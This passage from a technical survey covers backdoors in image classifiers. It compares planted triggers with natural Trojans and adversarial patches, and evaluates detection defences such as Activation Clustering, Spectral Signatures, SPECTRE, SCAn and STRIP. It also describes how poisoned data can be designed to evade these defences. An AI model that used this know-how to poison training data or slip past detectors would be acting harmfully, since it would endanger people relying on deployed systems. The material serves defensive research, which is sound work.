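A model's provenance, the record of who made it and who has had access to it since, can help distinguish a trigger from an adversarial patch. To optimize a patch that works only on one model, an attacker normally needs that model's weights or many of its outputs. If the patch was circulating before anyone outside the supplier had access to either, a planted trigger is more likely. A record that the weights changed after training would also make a planted trigger more likely.

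A defender might also test how easily they can make other patches that have the same effect as the suspected trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a way to construct these substitute triggers. In one experiment, at least one of four substitutes succeeded 100% of the time on each of eight poisoned TrojAI classifiers. Two clean classifiers put through the same procedure still classified more than half of the patched pictures correctly. However, two clean models are a small sample, and the contrast may depend on the procedure, since Reese and colleagues found optimized patches about as effective on clean models as on poisoned ones.

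### Natural Trojans

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), describe a natural Trojan as the result of clean training data in which a strong pattern appears with one label. The model learns the pattern as a shortcut, and anyone who works out the pattern can use it as a trigger. Tao and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a clean model has a natural backdoor if some fixed change to its inputs makes it give the wrong class while a person would still see the original one. Brown's toaster sticker satisfies this definition, so an adversarial patch can exploit a natural Trojan.

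Natural Trojans are very common under the broader definition. Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, and found at least one natural backdoor in each and 315 in total. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. The 315 include patches, colour filters, faint patterns over the whole picture and word triggers in text models, so the total is weak evidence of how common natural patch triggers are. Tao and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets, and to a lesser extent to the architecture and the training procedure.

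Some natural Trojans work because the patch resembles a feature of the target class. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a 25 × 25 patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked something like a junco's eyes and beak. In a TrojAI traffic-sign model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling the symbol was enough to make the model classify one as the other. A scanner that looks for small triggers reports both models as Trojaned.

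#### Why the geometry is the same

*Training with More Confidence* (also called the NONE paper, after its defence) explains why a model responds so similarly to planted and natural Trojans. An opaque patch sets certain pixels to fixed values and leaves the others free to vary. In a picture with only three pixel values (a, b, c), for example, a trigger might set c to 0.9. Every triggered picture then lies on the plane c = 0.9, whatever the values of a and b. If the model labels that whole plane "dog", adding the trigger to any picture makes the model label it "dog". With thousands of pixels, the plane becomes a higher-dimensional flat region, which Wang, Ding and colleagues call a hyperplane.

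They prove that a trigger with 100% success, in a model with no other triggers, corresponds to exactly one such region. The region follows from the way the patch replaces pixels, and the proof doesn't depend on how the model came to give the region a single label. A natural shortcut or a fixed-position adversarial patch that worked on every picture would correspond to the same kind of region, so the geometry can't show whether anyone planted the trigger.

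The paper attributes these regions to neurons that behave almost linearly. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input is nearly always positive, the neuron acts as a linear function. During training, NONE identifies such neurons, removes training pictures that activate them abnormally, and resets the neurons.

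NONE works far better against planted triggers than natural ones. Across the paper's main experiments, it reduced the average attack success rate of planted triggers from 93.34% to 1.91%. The figures below are for models trained on clean data, and each attack success rate is an average for reconstructed triggers covering 2% to 12% of the picture.

| Dataset and network | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, NONE | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, NONE |
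|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.62% | 34.21% | 91.02% | 86.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.88% | 37.49% | 90.78% | 81.83% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.09% | 56.68% | 99.88% | 99.04% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54.33% | 34.98% | 99.91% | 98.13% |

A natural trigger still worked on a third to more than half of the pictures after the defence. The most likely reason is that a planted trigger depends on a few neurons and a set of removable pictures, while a natural one may rely on features the model needs to classify ordinary pictures. The larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits that explanation.

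#### The search in the TrojAI models

The TrojAI evaluation team studied natural Trojans because, if clean models contained them, a detector might correctly find a trigger and still be marked wrong. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "Trojan" implies intent.

The team looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged, counting only each team's best detector. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models met this condition. The team then compared the misjudged models' training settings with those of 10,000 randomly drawn groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the misjudged models had more often received the strongest *adversarial training*, in which a network trains on deliberately perturbed pictures. But only six of the 144 clean models in that round met the condition, and other models with the same setting were not widely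 misjudged. Being misjudged doesn't show that a model contains a natural Trojan.

In the earlier *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues estimated that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The later analysis found only 2 misjudged models among the 72 clean ones in that round's test set. The first figure reflects what a trigger search could find, while the second counts the best detectors' mistakes. Some detectors probably discounted natural triggers by then.

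To test this more directly, the team optimized patches against both clean and poisoned models from the eleventh round. It placed them either in the top right corner of a 256 × 256 picture or on the traffic sign, in three sizes, and repeated each attack from five random starting patterns. It included the steps that had produced the original training pictures in the optimization, so that the patches would be as plausible as the planted triggers. A 48 × 48 patch in the corner consistently succeeded, apparently because the model treated it as the main sign. A 16 × 16 patch there typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, although it succeeded much more often on some models.

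The most important comparison is for patches that cover 5% to 15% of the sign, because the planted triggers were patches of that size. Clean and poisoned models gave similar results, except that some patches were unusually successful on poisoned models. Many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches caused the same misclassification as the trigger, and most looked similar to it.

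Reese and colleagues conclude that, apart from these rediscovered triggers, no patch of the planted form succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They therefore regard planted triggers as effectively a different class of attack and see no sign that natural vulnerabilities distorted the programme's results. Tao and colleagues' patch succeeded 93.82% of the time, so this gap isn't universal. Their patch attacked a different kind of model and didn't have to fit on a traffic sign or survive simulated weather. A success rate near 100% is some evidence of a planted trigger, but a cut-off at 80% would be unsafe outside the TrojAI set-up.

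The team also looked for shortcuts that don't involve a patch at all. In its example, a classifier of aerial pictures learns to associate football pitches with schools, and an adversary builds a pitch on a military base to disguise it. To find such features, the team compared the model's error rate p on n pictures with some attribute to its error rate p′ on n′ pictures without it:

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

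where p\* is the error rate on both groups together. With 30 errors in 100 pictures against 10 in 100, z is 3.5. In a satellite-image model, pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 o'clock had a z of −14.3 relative to other hours. That is a clear statistical difference, but z also grows with the number of pictures. The same error rates in groups of 10,000 would give 35. The score can therefore show that an attribute matters without showing that an attacker could make much use of it.

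#### Sorting natural triggers from planted ones

EX-RAY is an additional check for triggers that a scanner has already found. Suppose the trigger makes pictures of class V come out as class T. The method finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between V pictures and T pictures, also swap the labels. This set represents the ordinary difference between the classes. The method then finds a second set in the same way, using V pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally separate the classes, and the method treats it as natural.

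A simpler test, which measures the distance between the average signals for triggered pictures and for real pictures of the target class, fails to separate the two kinds of trigger. A natural trigger should be closer to the target class, but Liu, Shen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.74 in a clean model and 0.59 in a Trojaned one. In three TrojAI rounds, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of one leading scanner's false positives, while missed backdoors increased by 0% to 30%. A defender who uses it to avoid accusing honest suppliers may therefore let some dishonest ones through. The method also assumes that natural triggers resemble the difference between the classes, so an adversarial patch that looks like neither class could still be mistaken for a planted trigger.

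A defender who concludes that a trigger is natural should still treat it as a weakness. If the two classes look alike, as the hummingbird and the junco do, the confusion may be impossible to remove, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the model cautiously and tolerating some of these errors. They also suggest that publishers state how similar a model's classes are. If the classes look nothing alike, the dataset probably contains too many examples of one feature with one label, and better data may help. The defender can also retrain the model on pictures that carry the natural trigger but keep their correct labels. After either fix, the defender has to repeat the search, because the new model may have shortcuts of its own.

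### A backdoor direction inside the network

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, March 2026) looked for the difference between triggers and adversarial perturbations in a network's internal signals, using 33 backdoored models for its main results. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers, called a token, which the network updates layer by layer. In these models, an extra summary token collects information from the tiles and determines the prediction.

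For each layer, the researchers subtracted the signals for a clean picture from those for the same picture with the trigger, and averaged the differences over many pictures:

r = average of (signals with trigger − signals without trigger)

The backdoor direction, r, is the average of the differences. If two pictures give the differences (3, 0) and (4, 0), then r is (3.5, 0). Adding r to the signals for clean pictures, in all tokens of one layer, made the model assign 93.7% of those pictures to the target class. Subtracting r from the signals for triggered pictures restored the correct class for 53.8% of those pictures.

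They then removed that direction from the output of the network's weights by replacing the weights W with W − r·rᵀ·W, where r is the direction scaled to length 1. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a picture into the whole image. These interventions are good evidence that the direction helps cause the backdoor behaviour, since changing something merely correlated with that behaviour would not have had this effect.

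The signal from a subtle trigger spread over the whole picture reaches the summary token in earlier layers than the signal from a patch trigger. The distributed trigger changes every tile slightly, so the network can detect it in each token separately, whereas a fixed patch requires detectors that depend on position. In DeiT-S, a smaller model, adding the patch direction to the summary token worked only in the last few layers, while the direction for a warping trigger started to work around the middle layers.

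The researchers also created ordinary adversarial examples for these models, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and measured whether the change in the summary token pointed along the backdoor direction. For two distributed triggers, it did from the middle layers on, at least for pictures that the model assigned to the target class. For the BadNets patch, it did only in the last layers and more weakly, perhaps only because the model was now predicting the target class. At the higher poisoning rates, the BadNets models assigned about 5% of their adversarial examples to the target class and similar shares to some other classes.

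Adversarial perturbations returned between 20% and 50% of triggered pictures to their original class, and the change they caused in the later layers pointed strongly against the backdoor direction. Such perturbations can thus deactivate a patch backdoor, though they seldom activate it.

This suggests that ordinary adversarial examples and patch triggers mostly use different mechanisms, but the perturbations covered the whole picture and were too faint to form an opaque square, as an adversarial patch can. When the TrojAI team optimized patches against poisoned models, many of the patches reproduced the planted trigger, so an adversarial patch can activate the same behaviour. Karayalçin and colleagues note that most of their analysis requires the trigger, which a defender normally lacks. A defender who has a suspect patch could compute the average direction in which it changes the signals,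 but an adversarial patch also has such a direction, and the study didn't test whether the two can be told apart.

### When the difference matters

During an attack, the difference matters little to someone protecting a deployed system. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is equally dangerous whether the sticker exploits a planted backdoor or a natural weakness. Tao and colleagues call the two kinds of patch equally exploitable, and SentiNet, a per-image test described in a later section, targets both. The risks aren't quite equal in practice, because a planted trigger can be smaller and more reliable, and the attacker already knows it. To exploit a clean model, an attacker first has to find a patch that works.

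The difference is essential to anyone judging a supplier. Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that a model's makers aren't to blame for natural backdoors that arise because its classes are similar, but that a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it. Even then, the trigger is evidence only that somebody tampered, and the supplier may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data from elsewhere.

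Whether a result is a false positive therefore depends on the purpose of the test. For instance, trigger inversion sometimes returns adversarial noise instead of a planted pattern. A security team would still want to know that such noise controls the model's output, but a buyer would be wrong to use it to accuse the supplier of planting a backdoor.

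## Screening a batch of training images

A defender who holds the training images can try to remove the patched ones before anyone uses the model. The defender trains the model themselves, so nobody has tampered with the training procedure, but they don't know which class the attacker chose or what the trigger looks like.

Each test below starts with the defender training a network on the suspect data, so that the network learns any backdoor the data contains. The defender then runs every training image through the network, records the activations of a late layer, usually the last hidden one, and sorts them by label. A patched image of a dog and a real image of an airplane may both be labeled "airplane", but the network uses different features to classify them, so the activations for that label may split into two groups.

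Clean and poisoned images are much harder to separate by their raw pixels than by the network's activations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used activations to sort handwritten digits into clean and poisoned with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure was 58.6% accurate on the raw pixels.

### Activation Clustering

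A hidden layer can have thousands of outputs, which makes distances between pictures less informative. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each picture's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent sources of variation. They then divide each class into two groups with 2-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns every picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

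Since 2-means returns two groups even for a clean class, the defender needs another rule to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest rule compares their sizes. In the paper's experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while nearly all the poisoned pictures ended up in one group. A defender who expects an attacker to have poisoned at most 20% of a class flags any group that contains less than 20% of it. If an attacker adds 250 patched pictures to 5,000 clean ones and the algorithm separates them perfectly, the smaller group has 4.8% of the class, so the defender flags it.

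Another rule uses the silhouette score, which is high when two groups are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, preferably adjusted using trusted data. On the scores they report for clean and poisoned versions of ten classes (nine of images and one of film reviews), a cut-off of 0.10 would catch nine of the poisoned classes but also flag three clean ones. A cut-off of 0.12 would catch eight and flag no clean classes, and 0.15 would catch seven.

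Chen and colleagues prefer a slower rule. The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to classify the pictures in that group. The defender then divides the number of pictures that receive their original label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats the group as poisoned if the ratio is below 1. For example, if a group has 250 pictures labelled "airplane" and the new model classifies 5 as airplanes and 230 as dogs, the ratio is about 0.02. The result also shows the defender that the patched pictures were dogs. In the experiments, poisoned groups had ratios of 0.13 or less, and clean groups had ratios of at least 3.5.

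The defender can also look at the images. Chen and colleagues averaged one suspect group of images labeled "speed limit" and got a recognizable stop sign with a note stuck on it.

Detection was nearly perfect on digits with 10%, 15% or 33% poison, and perfect on US road signs with 15% or 33%. On the road signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so their experiments don't show how the method performs against a small amount of effective poison.

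### Spectral Signatures and the cost of a wrong guess

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the pictures in a class instead of dividing them into groups. They subtract the class average h̄ from each picture's activations h, then find the direction v along which the class varies most, called the top singular vector. Each picture's score is

τ = ((h − h̄)·v)²

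If the average activations are (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a picture with activations (6, 10) scores (5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8)² = 121, while one with activations (2, −1) scores 0.04. The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new model on the rest.

The method depends on v pointing towards the poison. A group of images far from the rest of its class adds variation in that direction, and a larger group adds more. Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking separates poisoned from clean images almost completely if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. The averages have to be about 11σ apart at ε = 5%, and about 24σ apart at 1%. A smaller gap may also be enough, but the proof doesn't cover it.

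Spectral Signatures has no rule for deciding whether a class contains poisoned images. The defender estimates the largest plausible poisoning rate, ε, and removes 1.5 times that share of the images in every class. In the experiments, ε is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean images in the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so adding 250 poisoned images to one class makes ε 5%, although they are only about 0.5% of the whole training set.

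For those 250 images, the rule removes 1.5 × 250 = 375 from the target class. Even with a perfect ranking, 125 of these are clean. The defender doesn't know the target class, so they also remove 375 clean images from each of the other nine classes, for a total loss of 3,500 clean images. The table shows the effect of other guesses, again with a perfect ranking.

| Guess for ε (true value 5%) | Removed from each class | Poisoned images left | Clean images lost, all ten classes |
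|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 100 | 1,350 |
| 3% | 225 | 25 | 2,025 |
| 5% | 375 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 750 | 0 | 7,250 |

A guess below two thirds of the true value always leaves some poisoned images in the training set. The 25 left after a guess of 3% would probably be harmless, but leaving 100 might keep the backdoor partly working. Guessing too high removes clean images, which matters less on CIFAR-10 than in a dataset with few images per class.

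Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images each, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. In 13 of them, the removal step left at most one poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57, but the retrained model assigned only 2.0% of images containing the trigger to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

### SPECTRE: measuring the clean images first

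*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found a range in which the attack works but Spectral Signatures fails. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, as the number of poisoned images fell, the defence stopped working at around 256 and the attack at around 64. Between those numbers, the backdoor worked but was too weak to dominate the variation in its class.

Suppose the clean pictures in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. The poisoned pictures are 5% of the class and lie 6 units away in the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 2.7, but the variance in the first direction is 100, so Spectral Signatures ranks the pictures by background.

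SPECTRE rescales the activations so that the clean pictures vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. The first direction now has a variance of 1 and the second still has 2.7, so the poison stands out. The defender has to estimate the clean variation from a class that contains poison. An ordinary estimate would include the poison in the normal spread, and whitening would then hide it, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small share of bad data. Such estimators need many samples, so the method reduces the activations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about a hundred before making the estimate.

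SPECTRE's final score is a compromise between a picture's total squared distance from the centre, which detects poison spread over many directions, and its distance along the top direction, which detects poison concentrated in one. The score includes every direction but gives more weight to those with unusually high variance. SPECTRE then removes the top 1.5ε by score, as Spectral Signatures does, but only from the class it identifies as the target.

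The table shows the attack success rate after Hayase and colleagues removed the suspect images and trained a new model. The trigger is a single pixel.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures made the backdoor stronger, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. The middle row conflicts with the results of Tran and colleagues, who removed most of the poison in attacks of the same size. The triggers differed, and they reported results for the layer where their method worked best on average. A defender can't identify that layer without knowing which images are poisoned. Either difference might explain part of the conflict.

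Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. SPECTRE found 124 of 125 poisoned images. It found 51 when it used an ordinary estimate of the variation instead of a robust one, and none without whitening.

To choose the target class, SPECTRE runs on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. It picked the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, it picks a class even when the whole dataset is clean, so the defender needs some other reason to suspect poison, along with an estimate of ε. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that on small synthetic training sets, SPECTRE worked well in some cases but was never more than 50% accurate on one dataset.

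### SCAn: one group or two

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced SCAn, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, which tests each class for poison without an estimate of ε. It treats a picture's activations as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + δ

The centre μ is the same for every picture in a class. The variation δ comes from things such as pose and lighting, and SCAn assumes δ has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images.

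For each class, SCAn then compares two explanations. In one, all the pictures vary around a single centre. In the other, some vary around one centre and the rest around another, and the method reassigns pictures between the two until the groups are stable. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much better two centres fit the data:

J = Σ [d²(r, μ) − d²(r, μⱼ)]

Here d² is the squared distance in units of the normal variation, and μⱼ is the centre of the picture's own group. In one dimension, suppose 95 pictures vary around 0 and 5 around 6, so the single centre of all 100 is at 0.3. If every picture lay exactly at its group's centre, J would be 95 × 0.3² + 5 × 5.7² = 171.

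Two centres nearly always fit somewhat better than one, even in a clean class. SCAn therefore rescales J to allow for the extra parameters and compares the result, J̄, across classes:

J\* = |J̄ − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD is the median distance of the classes' J̄ values from their median. SCAn flags a class if J\* exceeds exp(2), or about 7.39. With a median of 20 and a MAD of 4, SCAn would flag a class with J̄ = 100, whose J\* is 13.5, but not one with J̄ = 40, whose J\* is 3.4. The comparison assumes that most classes are clean.

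In the paper's tests on German road signs and CIFAR-10, both SCAn and Activation Clustering detected 95% of the target classes of ordinary backdoors without flagging any clean classes. When the trigger worked only on pictures from one class, Activation Clustering detected 95% of the target classes only if it also flagged 77.5% of the clean road-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, while SCAn flagged at most 0.15% of clean classes.

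SCAn's main drawback is that it needs clean data. The comparison used 1,000 clean images, but a set equal to 0.3% of the training data was enough in another test. The method still worked when 17% of the images in the supposedly clean set were contaminated.

### Testing what the suspect images have in common

The methods so far look for an unusual group, which could also be a natural one, such as seaplanes among airplanes. *Cluster impurity* also tests whether blurring the images in a group changes the model's decisions. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) divide each class into groups, choosing the number with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra groups. They blur every image by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and count how often the model's decision changes. Blurring seldom changes the decision for a clean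 airplane, but if it removes the trigger from a patched dog, the decision should change from "airplane" back to "dog". They flag a group if its impurity score, calculated from these changes, exceeds 0.2.

The test used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images, each with a faint change to a single pixel. Each cell in the table below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Amount added to the pixel's colour values | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Cluster impurity |
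|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.3%, 50% | 62.2%, 5.7% | 96.2%, 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 47.4%, 50% | 76.3%, 4.0% | 97.9%, 0.3% |
| 0.40 | 61.6%, 50% | 84.7%, 3.6% | 98.5%, 0.4% |

Xiang and colleagues fixed the false positive rate of Spectral Signatures at 50% and used one threshold for all classes, instead of removing the same share of images from each. In the first two rows, Spectral Signatures did worse than deleting half the images at random. They gave Activation Clustering an unrealistic advantage by applying it only to the attacked class and always removing the right group. They considered its reclassification rule impractical for datasets with many classes. They based their own method's cut-off of 0.2 on a clear gap in the scores from one of these experiments, so it may need adjusting for other data.

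The blur works less well on larger patches. Averaging four pixels reduces a change of 0.4 in one of them to 0.1, but the average inside a solid yellow square is still yellow, so only its edges change. A defender could use a stronger blur, but at some point that would also change the labels of clean pictures.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) avoids this problem by working with activations. Its method, CCA-UD, groups pictures with the DBSCAN algorithm. DBSCAN finds pictures with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance, joins neighbouring ones into groups, and treats isolated pictures as outliers. The defender doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and the groups can differ greatly in size, which 2-means handles badly.

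For each group, CCA-UD computes the average activations and subtracts the average for a few trusted images of the same class. It adds this difference to the activations of clean images from other classes and runs the results through the last part of the network. If the predicted class changes for a large share of these images, the method labels the group as poisoned. Adding activations that represent a trigger should make the network classify a dog as an airplane, but adding the difference between seaplanes and other airplanes shouldn't.

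Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on images of digits, clothes, traffic signs and faces, and on CIFAR-10. The triggers included square patches, patterns covering the whole image and triggers that change from image to image. They report that CCA-UD did better than earlier methods in every setting. However, it might flag clean images that share a strong natural shortcut, because adding that feature to other images could also change their predicted class.

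### When the poison doesn't form a separate group

All these methods rely on *latent separation*, the assumption that poisoned and clean images with the same label occupy different regions of the network's activations. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed this assumption for a diverse set of existing attacks but showed that an attacker can design poisoned data to violate it.

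The assumption is weakest when there are few poisoned images or the trigger is faint. A BadNets patch can work on CIFAR-10 with only 150 poisoned images, which is within the range where Spectral Signatures failed to detect a single-pixel trigger. The method might still detect the patch, since a solid patch probably separates poisoned from clean activations better than a single pixel does. In their 2021 overview, Guo and colleagues also cite the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as a case where the two sets of activations don't separate well. The number of poisoned images alone doesn't determine whether detection works, since Spectral Signatures still failed when Xiang and colleagues used 1,000.

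A rule that flags only small groups can miss the poison when there is too much of it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the poisoned share of the target class as p/(q + p), where p is the poisoning rate and q is the share of the dataset that belonged to the class before the attack. In CIFAR-10, q is 10%, so a poisoning rate of 10% poisons half the target class, and the rule fails even if the clean and poisoned images separate perfectly. If a rare sign makes up only 0.5% of a road-sign dataset, a poisoning rate of 0.5% would have the same effect. The reclassification rule and cluster impurity don't depend on the poison being the smaller group.

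Some attackers put the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. The labels are then correct, so no poisoned picture pairs a dog's features with an airplane's label. This attack also defeats cluster impurity, as Guo and colleagues point out in the CCA-UD paper, because the model still classifies a blurred airplane as an airplane. The reclassification rule should fail for the same reason.

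SPECTRE did much better on this kind of poison. In nine tests with correctly labelled images and small patches in the corners, it removed every poisoned image, including all 62 in the smallest attacks. Spectral Signatures removed all the poisoned images in two tests and at most 47 in each of the others. But these attacks also altered the poisoned images to make them harder to classify, which may have made them easier to separate from the clean ones. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that when the trigger was a faint pattern on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, Spectral Signatures found none of the poison while flagging 15% of the clean images, and the second group SCAn looks for didn't form.

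Detection seems to work even when the clean images in a class are varied. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with pictures of 4, 5 and 6. Activation Clustering still correctly classified 99.9% of the pictures as clean or poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the network must learn to tell the merged class from the source of the poison, but need not learn the differences within the class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class, poisoned it with patched cars, and removed all the poison in each of their eight tests.

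Those merged classes were still fairly simple, and the backdoors were planted. Tao and colleagues used normally trained models to calculate silhouette scores for sets of images, with and without images that carried a natural trigger. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher. A high score therefore doesn't prove poisoning, and Activation Clustering can't reliably find images that exploit a natural Trojan.

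In a 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still describe spectral and activation filters as effective against many patch attacks that change image labels. For attacks on the weights of a finished model, they recommend checking the model's origin and integrity. Newer defences also include spectral scores. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It flags images that score well above the class average instead of removing a fixed share, so a class with no unusual scores can keep all its images.

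## Checking images that reach a deployed classifier

A defender who can't inspect the training images can still test each image that reaches the model and reject only the suspicious ones.

Most of these tests rely on the trigger's strong influence on the model's output. If the defender changes a clean picture of a stop sign enough, the model stops classifying it as a stop sign. But if a sticker causes the model to output "speed limit", that label should persist through the same changes as long as the sticker survives them. The tests differ in how they change the picture and how they measure the effect.

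### STRIP: blending the picture with clean ones

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlay each incoming picture on N clean ones, drawn at random from a set that the defender has kept back, and run all the blends through the model. N was 100 in their main tests. For each blend, they calculate the entropy of the model's prediction:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ·log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability of class i. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two classes. The picture's score, H, is the average of Hₙ over the N blends, and a low score is suspicious.

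Suppose three blends of a clean picture give the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Their entropies are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.16, so the score is 1.22. If the picture contains a trigger, every blend might give (0.99, 0.01, 0), which gives a score of 0.08.

Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend without comparing labels across blends. If the model labeled one blend a cat and the next a truck, each with 100% confidence, the score would be 0 and STRIP would flag the picture. This probably matters little in practice, because overlaying two pictures usually lowers the model's confidence.

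The defender has no triggered pictures, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues compute the scores of held-out clean pictures, assume that they follow a normal distribution, and choose the share of clean pictures they are willing to reject. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If the clean scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is

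1.2 − 2.33 × 0.25 ≈ 0.62

A defender who accepts 2% can raise the threshold to 0.69, and one who accepts only 0.5% must lower it to 0.56. The triggered picture above fails and the clean one passes at any of these thresholds.

The table gives the results at a 1% false positive rate. Each row comes from 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures.

| Pictures and trigger | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Threshold | Triggered pictures missed |
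|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits, heart as large as the picture | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German road signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

According to the paper, a 1% false positive rate always kept the misses below 1%, but the first row contradicts this. On the digits, the normal approximation gives a negative threshold for a false positive rate of 0.05%. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP would flag nothing at that threshold.

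On CIFAR-10 with the small trigger, the lowest score of any clean picture was 0.029 and the highest score of any triggered picture was below 0.00000001. This wide gap lets the defender use fewer blends. On the road signs, ten blends were enough to separate the two groups completely. Making and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary prediction. To choose the number of blends, N, without triggered pictures, the defender can increase it until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much.

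### Where blending fails

STRIP detected both large and faint triggers well in the original tests. When Gao and colleagues spread a cartoon cat over the whole picture at an opacity of 0.3, every triggered picture scored lower than every clean one. With a small trigger at an opacity of 0.1, STRIP missed 0.10% of the triggered pictures at a 0.5% false positive rate.

A later test was much less favourable to STRIP. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) ran it on 15 attacks. Against a white square on German road signs, STRIP had an AUC of 0.932, but with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean validation images, it lowered attack success only from 97.4% to 97.1%.

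A test can have a high AUC and still miss every triggered image at a practical threshold. Suppose every triggered image scores lower than 93.2% of the clean ones but higher than the other 6.8%. The AUC is then 0.932, yet a threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of clean images catches no triggered images. This is possible because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no defender would choose.

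Fu and colleagues say STRIP performed poorly because they allowed each method only 130 clean pictures and because blending can disable the trigger. An equal blend of two pictures halves the trigger's opacity, so a model that learned to respond to an opaque square may not respond to a faded one. Differences in triggers and networks may explain the rest of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues.

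STRIP also depends on the trigger working whatever else the picture contains. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a trigger that made it classify pictures from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but the trigger worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a picture of a dog that has the trigger with a picture of a ship weakens the dog's features, which this backdoor needs, so the prediction becomes less certain. The scores of triggered and clean pictures still had different distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use the difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers. Fu and colleagues tested STRIP against a trigger that made a model classify each digit as the next one up, and measured an AUC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing.

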